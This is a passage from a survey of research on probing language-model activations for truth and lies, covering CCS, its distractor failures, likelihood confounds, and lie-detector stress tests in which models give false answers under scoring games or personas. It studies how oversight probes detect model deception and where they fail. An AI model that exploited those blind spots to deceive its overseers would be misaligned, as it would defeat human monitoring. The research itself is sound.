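Farquhar and colleagues tested what training does in practice on three models: Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind; T5-11B; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with two standard unsupervised methods that work on the difference between the two activations in a pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and k-means sorts them into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

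Their first experiment applied the four-question example to film reviews from the IMDb dataset. They randomly added "Banana" to half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted the sentiment of the reviews well without the extra words, but accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when the words were added. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS's results varied by seed, and a substantial number of seeds separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

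It may seem odd that a probe for "Banana" could satisfy the loss at all, given that both halves of a pair end with the same word. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would score both halves 1, for a consistency term of 1. But a model can also encode how the added word combines with the answer word. If "positive" and "Banana" count as +1, and "negative" and "Shed" as −1, then their product is:

| Ending of the prompt | Answer word | Added word | Product |
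|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The product has opposite values in the two halves of each pair, as the loss requires. Normalisation doesn't remove it, because it averages zero over the "positive" halves and over the "negative" halves. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an irrelevant word misleads the probe through this kind of combination. The truth of a completed prompt has the same form, since it depends on whether the answer word matches the review. Normalising over the whole dataset therefore can't remove the distraction without also removing truth.

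The effect was weaker elsewhere. On DBpedia, a dataset for identifying the topic of a text, PCA and k-means still found the correct topic in Chinchilla's activations despite the added words, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the added word. T5-FLAN-XXL was also less affected. On T5-11B, the unsupervised methods performed at about chance on DBpedia although logistic regression could solve the task, so the activations contained the information, but not prominently enough for the unsupervised methods to find it. These results fit Farquhar and colleagues' explanation that unsupervised methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent. They concede that real datasets are unlikely to contain patterns as crude as "Banana" and "Shed", but researchers usually do not know which subtler ones a dataset contains, so they cannot remove them in advance.

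### Alice's opinion

The next experiment used a more realistic distraction, another person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Each review was followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then "I think it is" with one of the two answers. On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. Stating her opinion once was enough to produce this pattern on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but on T5-FLAN-XXL the pattern was clear only after several repetitions.

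Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probe may only detect whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match. This explanation is simpler than saying that the probe found Alice's belief in place of the model's own, and it fits the results equally well. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the half ending in "positive" has matching words and the half ending in "negative" doesn't. A probe for matching words therefore has a very low loss and predicts Alice's opinion perfectly, without any representation of Alice as someone who holds beliefs. The experiment shows that a stated opinion can change what the probe detects, but not that the probe detects a character's beliefs.

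Their third experiment removed the explicit opinion. The prompt gave worked examples from DBpedia in which Alice identified the topic correctly unless it was a company, in which case she gave the wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. The probe then had to classify a new text without Alice's answer in the prompt. Half the test texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to decide which end of the probe meant "true", so that this choice would not hide the effect.

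On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. These runs differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. PCA and k-means almost never predicted her wrong answers and stayed accurate on companies. The other two models did not show the effect. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes were accurate throughout, and T5-11B's seemed mostly to separate companies from everything else, whether or not Alice disliked them.

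Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three smaller models either. Most CCS probes on Mistral-7B were accurate about companies, and none came close to following Alice consistently. The model's own answers did follow her, and their accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39%. Accuracy fell from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 39% for Phi-2. So in this test the unsupervised probes recovered the right answer while the model output the wrong one, as Burns and colleagues had hoped. Laurito and colleagues think the results differ from those on Chinchilla probably because smaller models represent Alice's opinion less clearly. That explanation is worrying for the method because it implies that the distraction grows with model size, but it rests on comparing one large model with a few small ones that also differ in other ways.

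These experiments use a character mainly to distract unsupervised methods. A related question arises for probes trained with labels when the model itself plays the character.

### The wording of the prompt

Prompt wording can change what an unsupervised probe finds, even without a planted feature. Farquhar and colleagues also tried three wordings for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default wording asked whether a proposed answer was true or false. A "literal" version added instructions to take each question literally and avoid popular myths, and a "professor" version attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default wording and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other models, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance.

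Laurito and colleagues repeated this on Mistral-7B. They found many of the TruthfulQA questions ambiguous and the results too variable to interpret, so they relied on CommonClaim, another dataset of true and false claims. Average accuracy was:

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

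Laurito and colleagues suggest that the wording changes the knowledge itself, because the model simulates a more careful speaker. But a linear probe trained with labels was equally accurate under all three wordings (last row), so the default prompt evidently did not remove the information. It seems to have made truth less prominent relative to other features, which matters only to methods that search for the most prominent one. Either way, accuracy on labelled questions is the only evidence here that one wording is better than another, and no such evidence is available for questions without known answers.

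### Why principal components do nearly as well

Methods without the CCS loss do nearly as well as CCS, which suggests that the loss is not what identifies truth. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's observation that PCA on the differences within contrast pairs was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original study. In their own experiments, the two methods gave the same answer more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. (Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions.) They conclude that much of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency condition.

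There is a mathematical reason for the similarity. Let X be the value of the "Yes" half along some direction and Y the value of the "No" half. After normalisation both average zero, and as Laurito and colleagues show, the variance that PCA maximises is then

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY),

where E is the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The third adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Farquhar and colleagues describe PCA as ignoring the consistency structure entirely, but the formula shows that applying PCA to differences rewards it implicitly. The agreement between the methods is therefore less surprising than it first appears. Their practical conclusion still holds, because PCA reaches a similar result by looking for the largest variation, whatever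 its source.

The formula also helps explain a problem with unbalanced data. Burns and colleagues used equal numbers of each answer in every dataset, which requires knowing the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unequal numbers can prevent CCS from working. Suppose truth adds 1 to an activation and falsehood subtracts 1. If half the answers are "Yes", the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair is 2 or −2 equally often, with a variance of 4. If 90% are "Yes", the variance is only 1.44, because subtracting the average during normalisation removes most of the truth signal. An irrelevant word that splits the questions evenly still has a variance of 4, so it becomes more prominent than truth.

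Another problem is that the CCS search does not lead to a unique direction. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Roger's re-analysis produced several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy. Different directions can sort the same statements in the same way, as the difference-of-means and logistic probes did with Paris and Tokyo. The choice between them matters only for statements they classify differently, and these may well be the ones for which nobody has labels.

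### Are there few enough candidates to list?

Farquhar and colleagues describe Burns's reply to the objection that other features resemble truth. He accepted that a model would contain some such features, but expected them to be few enough that a researcher could list them and work out which one represented the model's own knowledge. If only two candidates remained, one for what people believe and one for what the model believes, a researcher might tell them apart with questions beyond human knowledge, because only the second should give confident answers. With eight candidates, three well-chosen yes/no tests could be enough.

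Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and models can represent many features at once. Each set of beliefs would satisfy negation consistency about as well as the model's own. Adding further logical conditions might exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but a coherent character's beliefs would satisfy those conditions too.

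No one in this disagreement has measured the number in dispute. Farquhar and colleagues argue for their answer on conceptual grounds and call its extension to future methods speculative. Their strongest evidence that a probe can find a character's view is the experiment with Alice's unstated opinion, which worked with one method on one model. But the burden of proof is arguably on those who propose the method. To use the list, a researcher would need to know that it was complete and that it included the model's own knowledge, and high accuracy on questions that humans can answer doesn't show either.

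### Normalising within clusters

Cluster normalisation, Laurito and colleagues' method, can remedy some distractions. It first averages the two activations in each contrast pair. Features with opposite values in the two halves, including truth, should cancel out, while features that both halves share, such as "Banana", remain. The method then clusters the pairs by these averages and normalises the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster. CCS or PCA then proceeds as usual.

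The Banana and Shed table shows why this can work. Among the "Banana" prompts alone, the product is +1 for every "positive" half and −1 for every "negative" half. Subtracting the average within the cluster reduces it to zero. The correct answers still vary within the cluster, so the truth signal survives. Average accuracy on Mistral-7B over 50 fits was:

| Test | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Logistic regression |
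|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| CommonClaim, default wording | PCA | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| CommonClaim, default wording | CCS | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The improvement on random words is large, and results for five other models were broadly similar. When the prompts included Alice's opinion, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B with ordinary normalisation fell to about chance accuracy. Only a few had learned her opinion, so including it disrupted the search more often than it led probes to that opinion. Cluster normalisation restored much of the lost accuracy for CCS, though it made the probes worse on Phi-2. It did not change the effect of prompt wording, which had no separate feature to remove.

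The method also relies on the distraction being unrelated to truth. If every "Banana" prompt contained a positive review and every "Shed" prompt a negative one, the correct answer would not vary within either cluster, and normalisation would remove the information about truth along with the effect of the word. If the overlap were only partial, normalisation would remove some of that information. Laurito and colleagues do not claim that the method separates a model's knowledge from a simulated character's, and it has no obvious way to do so, since a character's beliefs can vary within a cluster just as truth does.

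### Newer methods

Schouten and Bloem (2025) have since rewritten CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard linear algebra problem with an exact solution, and report similar performance on a range of datasets. An exact solution doesn't depend on random starting weights, so it removes one source of the split results that Farquhar and colleagues saw between seeds. An eigenproblem also gives a ranked set of directions instead of a single one, which could help list candidates as Burns suggested. But the top-ranked direction may not be truth. If the method consistently found an irrelevant feature such as "Banana", it would be more stable than CCS but no more informative about what a model knows.

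In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, present a different approach, an algorithm that draws out a pretrained model's skills without human labels. They report that it is competitive with human supervision on TruthfulQA, checking solutions to school mathematics problems, and judging how helpful answers are. They also used it to train a chat assistant that outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision. These practical results are stronger than any from CCS, and they suggest that pretrained models contain much of what human labels would teach them.

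The TruthfulQA comparison still doesn't show that the method measures what the model knows. It uses answers that humans have settled on, so a feature for what well-informed people believe would do as well as one for the model's own view. CCS also achieved high accuracy on ordinary datasets before anyone added "Banana" to the prompts. A convincing test of a label-free method would add a distraction or a character's opinion to the data and check which feature the method returns.

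## Whether a probe reads truth or likely text

The words "Banana" and "Shed" mislead a probe only if someone adds them to the prompts, but likelihood can mislead a probe on unaltered prompts, because every language model computes it and it often correlates with truth.

### The likelihood argument

A language model is trained to predict the next token, so its activations must carry information about which text is likely. True sentences are often more likely than false ones, since people write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Japan". Training a probe rewards any feature that agrees with the labels, so a probe trained on true and false sentences may learn to detect likely text rather than truth.

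A probe that only reads how likely a text is would be poorly suited to finding hidden knowledge. The model's output already provides that likelihood, so the probe could not show knowledge missing from the output. It would also tend to mark popular misconceptions as true, because they are likely text.

In one set of paired chat answers from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the true answer was more likely than the false one in 83% of pairs on average. A probe could therefore do well by reading likelihood alone, but this result does not show that any probe does so.

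### Other properties that go with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the problem is wider than any one confounder. A researcher can train a supervised probe only on statements that the model is in a position to know and that humans can label with confidence. This excludes "France is hexagonal", which is ambiguous, and "We are morally responsible for our choices", which is contested. On the statements that remain, many properties coincide with truth almost perfectly. A probe could learn any of these:

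- the sentence is true and contains no negation
- the sentence is true and easy to verify online
- the sentence is true or appears in textbooks
- the scientific community accepts the sentence
- a particular person believes the sentence

Better training data can rule out some of these candidates. But separating truth from "accepted by the scientific community" would require statements that the scientific community is wrong about, and nobody can label those reliably. Labelling errors add to the problem. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the sentence that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. If it is labelled true, a probe for common belief will fit the data better than a probe for truth.

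Farquhar and colleagues' proofs about the CCS loss showed that training a probe without labels does not help. Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar argument that also covers methods that impose all the axioms of probability. For any property P, such as "commonly believed", a sentence is either "true and P" or "false or not P", so the two probabilities always sum to one. The axioms therefore rule out some properties, but they do not uniquely identify truth.

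Their next objection is that even a perfectly accurate probe might not measure the model's beliefs. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's predictions, but they are not his views. Training similarly optimizes a probe's scores for accuracy, without requiring them to match the model's degrees of belief.

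Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding to explain what is missing. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses it in its task, and it can misrepresent the property. The forecasts fail the second condition because the uncle trades on his own predictions instead. High probe accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. The third is hard to reconcile with supervised training, because when a model's belief is false, correct labels push the probe away from that belief.

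One proposed test would measure degrees of belief more directly. The researcher gives the model a prompt describing an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, then probes the statement "The ball drawn is purple". The correct score is 0.4, so the labels cover uncertain cases as well as certain ones.

### Whether predicting text requires tracking truth

Some critics would reject the question because they deny that language models have beliefs. Bender and colleagues (2021) called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together word sequences without reference to meaning. Shanahan (2022) argued that a bare language model only predicts which words follow which, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth.

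Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she needs accurate beliefs about companies to make money. In decision theory, an agent that maximises expected utility values only utility, but it uses beliefs to choose its actions. Similarly, tracking truth could help a model predict text.

The reply removes an argument that models lack beliefs, without showing that they have them. Levinstein and Herrmann cite theoretical work on environments where accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and others where an agent does better without forming beliefs at all. They consider it largely an empirical question whether tracking truth helps a model predict text enough for the model to learn to do it. The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues shows that it can, at least when true statements appear mostly alongside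 other true statements. A critic could still object that an internal variable that tracks truth is not part of a model of the world. Levinstein and Herrmann leave that open and suggest studying which variables models use to predict text.

### Statements on which truth and likelihood come apart

Marks and Tegmark tested the likelihood explanation on three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote simple statements from fixed templates and added a negated version of each. Adding "not" reverses a sentence's truth but often leaves the likely ending unchanged. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. The correlation between truth and the log probability that this model gives to a statement was:

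| Statements | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The city of … is in … | 0.85 |
| The Spanish word … means … | 0.95 |
| The city of … is not in … | −0.63 |
| The Spanish word … does not mean … | −0.89 |

A probe that reads likelihood should do well on datasets where true statements tend to be more likely than false ones, and worse than chance where false statements tend to be more likely. To get such a probe, Marks and Tegmark built a training set with no factual statements. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages and ended each with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart were accurate on the Spanish translations but fell below chance on datasets where truth and likelihood are negatively correlated.

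Probes trained on city statements and their negations generalised better to negated Spanish translations than probes trained on the affirmative city statements alone. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of −0.89 in those translations, so a probe cannot succeed on them by reading likelihood. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the models encode something about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

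Plots of the activations suggest why negations help. Marks and Tegmark projected activations from the end of each statement onto the two directions of greatest variation, and true statements visibly separated from false ones. But in some layers of the 13B model, the direction that separated the city statements was at right angles to the one that separated their negations. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model encodes both truth and a second feature, "close association", such as that between Beijing and China.

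A small invented example shows how this would work. Let the first number in each activation stand for truth and the second for close association:

| Statement | True? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 1) |
| Paris is in Japan | no | (−1, −1) |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | (1, −1) |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 1) |

The difference of means is (2, 2) for the affirmative statements and (2, −2) for the negated ones, which are at right angles. For all four statements together it is (2, 0), which has no association component. If the model encoded only association, the affirmative and negated directions would be exactly opposite, as Marks and Tegmark found in early layers. In later layers the two directions aligned, as they would if truth had become the more prominent feature.

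In the two larger models, probes also transferred well between topics. Probes trained on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", together with "smaller than" versions, were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. Number comparisons share almost no vocabulary or structure with translations, so the probes must have learned something fairly general. This result alone doesn't rule out that they read likelihood, though, because a likelihood probe also does well on the affirmative translations.

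These controls rule out likelihood as the whole explanation, but they do not separate truth from common belief, as Marks and Tegmark say. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose simple, uncontroversial statements whose labels any educated person would agree with. An association feature that the model reverses after "not" would also fit these results.

### Shifting activations along the truth direction

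Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use the directions that their probes find. To locate the relevant activations, they first gave the model a few labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". Replacing activations at the end of the Chicago statement and at its full stop moved the model's answer towards "TRUE".

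They then shifted the activations in that region along each probe's direction. The measure of success compares the model's average P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) before and after the shift:

effect = (false statements after shift − false statements before) / (true statements − false statements before).

If false statements average −0.8 and true ones 0.8, and the shift raises the false ones to 0.4, the effect is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model treats false statements exactly like true ones. Marks and Tegmark also ran the reverse test, subtracting the direction from true statements. The difference-of-means probes had these effects on Spanish translations:

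| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Directions from logistic regression had much weaker effects on the 13B model (0.13 and 0.19 for cities), even though they classified the translations about as accurately. The grammar probes showed the same mismatch between how accurately a probe reads information and how much the model uses it.

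The last row complicates the case that probes read truth. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text, with no true or false statements, made the model treat false translations as true about as well as several of the truth directions did. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and suggest that the 0.95 correlation between truth and likelihood may explain it. If so, the Spanish translations were a poor choice for this experiment, since that correlation is higher than in any other dataset for which one is reported. Repeating the interventions on negated translations would have been more informative. The 70B model's results do favour truth when the intervention is meant to make it treat true statements as false, with effects of 0.89 or more for the truth directions and 0.27 for the likelihood direction.

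### Making the false answer likelier

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a paper from September 2026, separates truth from likelihood with a game instead of negation. The prompt shows completed rounds of yes/no questions, such as whether 7 is a prime number, in which a false answer earns one point and a true answer earns none. After the first few rounds, every answer shown is false. By round 17, the model gives another false answer a high probability. The test set has 100 pairs of final answers, one true and one false, and the false answer was more likely in every pair.

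A probe that read only likelihood would have an AUROC near 0 on this test. The paper tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions (the first two rows):

| Training data | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements with negations, plain text | 0.982 | 0.956 | 0.592 |
| The same statements in chat format | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.999 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 | 0.870 | 0.302 |
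| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.370 | 0.526 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.720 | 0.471 | 0.788 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Chat answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.639 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.257 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.573 | 0.476 |

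The probes trained on plain facts and their negations mostly passed, which agrees with Marks and Tegmark's results. The two probes that relied on instructions did worse. Their training examples pair the same true facts with opposite instructions, so the training never contrasts a true statement with a false one.

No probe scored near 0, so none of them tracks likelihood alone. Scores around 0.5 show that a probe fails to track truth here, but not what it tracks instead. False answers also earn points in this game, so a probe that responds to playing along with the prompt would score badly for that reason. High scores are ambiguous too, because the prompt in the published example states the correct answer to each question as a "factual assessment", and a probe could score high by detecting whether the reply matches it.

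The paper's own probe scored at least 0.993 on all three models. Its training data include questions that the model was told to answer wrongly. On these, the model assigns more than 99% of the probability to the wrong answer, so tracking likelihood doesn't help the probe fit the labels. But the older probe trained on facts in chat format scored 1.000 on Llama and 0.999 on Gemma 4 without such questions, so training on them isn't always necessary to pass this test.

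### False answers that resemble recall

A model can also assign a high probability to a false statement because it strongly associates the subject with the wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name and "Chicago" often appear together. By contrast, the model may complete a sentence about an obscure person with "Portland" without associating that person with the city.

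Cheang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 complete 12,293 factual statements. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked later tokens from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

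The activations of associated errors largely overlapped with those of correct answers. At layer 25 of Llama, activations at the last prompt token had an average similarity of about 0.2 within each of these two groups, but about 0.5 among unassociated errors, which formed a separate cluster. When the model has little information about the subject, its activations seem to reflect mainly the question's template.

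Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the resemblance between associated errors and correct answers follows from their sorting, which selected associated errors for their reliance on the subject. But corrupting the activations at the subject or at the last token also affected both in similar ways, and the sorting did not use those tests.

They then trained separate probes to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error. The AUROCs, with two simpler scores for comparison, were:

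| Score | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

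Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject rather than whether the answer is true. The right-hand column for each model supports this. Counting a subject's monthly Wikipedia views, without using a language model, detects unassociated errors almost as well as some of the probes do. A probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on such errors may therefore be detecting little more than whether the subject is unfamiliar.

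The word "mainly" in their conclusion matters because the last-token probe still reached 0.69 on associated errors, while the answer's probability did no better than guessing. The probe therefore picked up some information about correctness beyond probability. It also used only the model's final layer, at the point where the answer was about to begin, whereas Marks and Tegmark found the clearest structure in the middle layers, after the model had read a complete statement. A probe has more information available once the claim is complete.

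The distinction matters most for well-known subjects. Among the least popular third of subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so almost three in ten errors were associated, the kind that probes detect poorly. An average AUROC therefore depends heavily on how many obscure subjects are in the test set.

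Fine-tuning ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions it had got wrong while still answering those it had got right. It refused 82% of new questions when trained and tested on unassociated errors, but only 33% when trained and tested on associated errors.

### Evidence from the question and from the answer

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied where a probe's information comes from. They trained probes to detect wrong answers from 12 models on four question-answering datasets. They then blocked attention to each question's key words and checked whether the probe classified the answer differently. For the answer "Columbia", the key words included "capital" and "South Carolina".

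For some answers, which Luo and colleagues call question-anchored, the probe's prediction flipped, so the probe had relied on information passing from the question to the answer. For the rest, which they call answer-anchored, the probe's score barely changed. It also barely changed when they removed the question and gave the model only its own answer.

Without the question, nothing determines whether "Columbia" is correct. An answer-anchored probe must be using some property of the answer text that correlates with correctness. Luo and colleagues don't identify the property. One possibility is that models guess in recognisable ways, for example by producing common names when they lack better information.

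Question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned more popular subjects, while answer-anchored ones were more common for obscure subjects. This fits Cheang and colleagues' results fairly well. A probe can do well on obscure subjects by detecting a guess. It uses the question on popular subjects, but that doesn't mean it checks the answer against a stored fact. The strength of an association also depends on the question, so blocking attention cannot distinguish a probe that reads truth from one that reads recall.

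The two kinds of evidence seem to need different probes. Training one probe for each kind and combining them raised AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.887 to 0.921 on PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure subjects, and from 0.702 to 0.746 on Natural Questions. Combining the probes at random lowered AUROC.

Luo and colleagues also compared probes with simpler scores, including an uncertainty score based on the lowest logit in Llama's answer. On PopQA, this score reached 0.854, only slightly below the ordinary probe's 0.887. On HotpotQA, where answers require combining several facts, it reached 0.613 and the probe 0.822. How much a probe adds to a likelihood-based score thus varies greatly between datasets, and a result on one is weak evidence about another.

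### The answer-basin hypothesis

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that probes for correctness, safety and bias read how strongly the model favours each answer, rather than the concepts themselves.

Yu and colleagues base their measure on the mass of answer basins rather than the likelihood of a sentence. An answer basin is the set of all continuations that give the same answer, and its mass is their total probability. If a model outputs "Volvo" with probability 0.2 and "The company is Volvo" with probability 0.1, and no other continuation gives that answer, the mass is 0.3. For multiple-choice questions, they use the probabilities of the option labels, so the logarithm of the ratio between two masses is the logit margin between the two labels.

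This version of the likelihood argument is harder to refute with negations. "Paris is not in France" is likely text, but a model asked whether it is true may still put most of its probability on the correct answer, "No". Marks and Tegmark's controls separate truth from the likelihood of a statement, but leave open whether truth can be separated from the answer the model gives the highest probability.

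The hypothesis predicts that, before the model answers, one direction shows how concentrated the model's probability is across the possible answers, measured as the sum of their squared probabilities. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and certainty in one answer gives 1. After an answer, another direction should rank the possible answers to a question by probability.

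Yu and colleagues tested four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. Probes for concentration ordered 63% to 78% of question pairs correctly, depending on the model and dataset. Guessing would order 50% correctly, and the idealised hypothesis requires 100%, so the direction exists only approximately.

Their main experiment tested the second prediction. They trained two probes to score the correct answer higher than the wrong one. The first was trained on pairs in which the model strongly favoured the correct answer, and the second on pairs in which it strongly favoured the wrong one. In all twelve comparisons, using the same new questions for both probes, the first did better than a baseline that used the answers' average log probability, and the second did worse. A third probe was trained only on wrong answers, to pick the more probable of two. It still selected correct answers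 on new questions better than the baseline on two datasets, ARC-Challenge and SafetyBench.

Interventions followed the same pattern. Yu and colleagues added a fixed vector, built to favour correct answers, to the activations of Gemma-3-4B. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, whether it was correct or wrong.

These results fit another explanation equally well. A model may favour an answer because it represents that answer as true. If so, it is mistaken in most pairs where it favours the wrong answer, and a probe trained on those pairs to score the correct answer higher would learn to give lower scores to answers the model represents as true. The third probe would work for a similar reason, since the model probably represents the more likely of two wrong answers as more plausible. Lu's finding that correctness probes rank wrong answers the model endorses above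 correct answers it rejects can be explained in the same two ways. The experiments are good evidence that probes follow the model's assessment more closely than the facts, but they don't show that this assessment is only a preference among outputs.

To test whether a probe reads truth or likely text, we need cases where the model favours an answer for some reason other than its truth. In the scoring game, for example, the model puts nearly all the probability on the false answer, so a probe that reads the probability of each answer should rank the answers backwards. Yet the probe trained on plain facts in chat format scored 1.000 on Llama 3.3 70B. This result counts against the strict hypothesis, though the test used other models and the prompt stated the correct answers.

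In a second case, Gekhman and colleagues' probe sometimes gave the top rank to answers that the model almost never produces. The form of the names could still explain some of those rankings.

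## Whose belief a probe reads when the model plays a role

Role-play is another case in which a model favours an answer for a reason other than its truth. A chatbot normally answers that the Earth travels around the Sun, but if its instructions begin "You are a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer", it answers that the Sun travels around the Earth. The same weights produce both answers, so what "the model" believes depends on whether one means the assistant or the astronomer. A probe may be reading the assistant's view if it scores the astronomer's answer as false, or the astronomer's view if it scores that answer as true.

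A model can also represent two views at once. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that linear probes can recover both what a story's main character believes and what an all-knowing observer would believe, though the activations generally reflect the observer's belief more strongly. That character, like Alice in the experiments on unsupervised probes, is someone the text describes. It is harder to say whose view counts as the model's own in role-play, where the model speaks as the character.

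### Default belief as a reference point

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses the ordinary assistant as its reference. It defines a model's default belief as the answer the model gives consistently in that role, with no incentive to say otherwise. To check whether the model had a default belief, the researchers gave it the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) "You are a helpful assistant" and sampled five answers to each question. They dropped questions on which the assistant's answer contradicted the facts.

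The assistant is a reasonable choice of persona. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes the view that training a chatbot selects and refines one of the many personas a model learns from text. It also describes work that found a dominant direction in the activations that corresponds to how strongly a model is operating as that assistant.

Under this definition, an answer that contradicts the default belief is a lie, even when the character would say it sincerely. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* justifies this on safety grounds, because users see the same false content whatever the model's internal reason for producing it. But a lie in this sense is not evidence of an intention to deceive. Similarly, Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that an objective does not become the model's own just because the prompt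 gives it to a character.

The definition covers only facts that the assistant already states, so it leaves out answers the assistant never gives, such as those that Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked first although they never appeared in 1,000 samples. Anyone could learn the default belief that a probe recovers by asking the same model in a fresh conversation. Because the researchers dropped the assistant's errors, truth and default belief have the same labels throughout the dataset, so it cannot be used to tell which of the two a probe follows.

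### Fifteen personas who contradict the facts

The dataset has 15 personas, some contemporary (such as a flat-earther and an astrologer), some fictional (such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*) and some historical (such as a medieval physician). Each persona has about 100 yes/no questions on which its views conflict with reality. The system prompts describe the persona but do not tell it what to answer.

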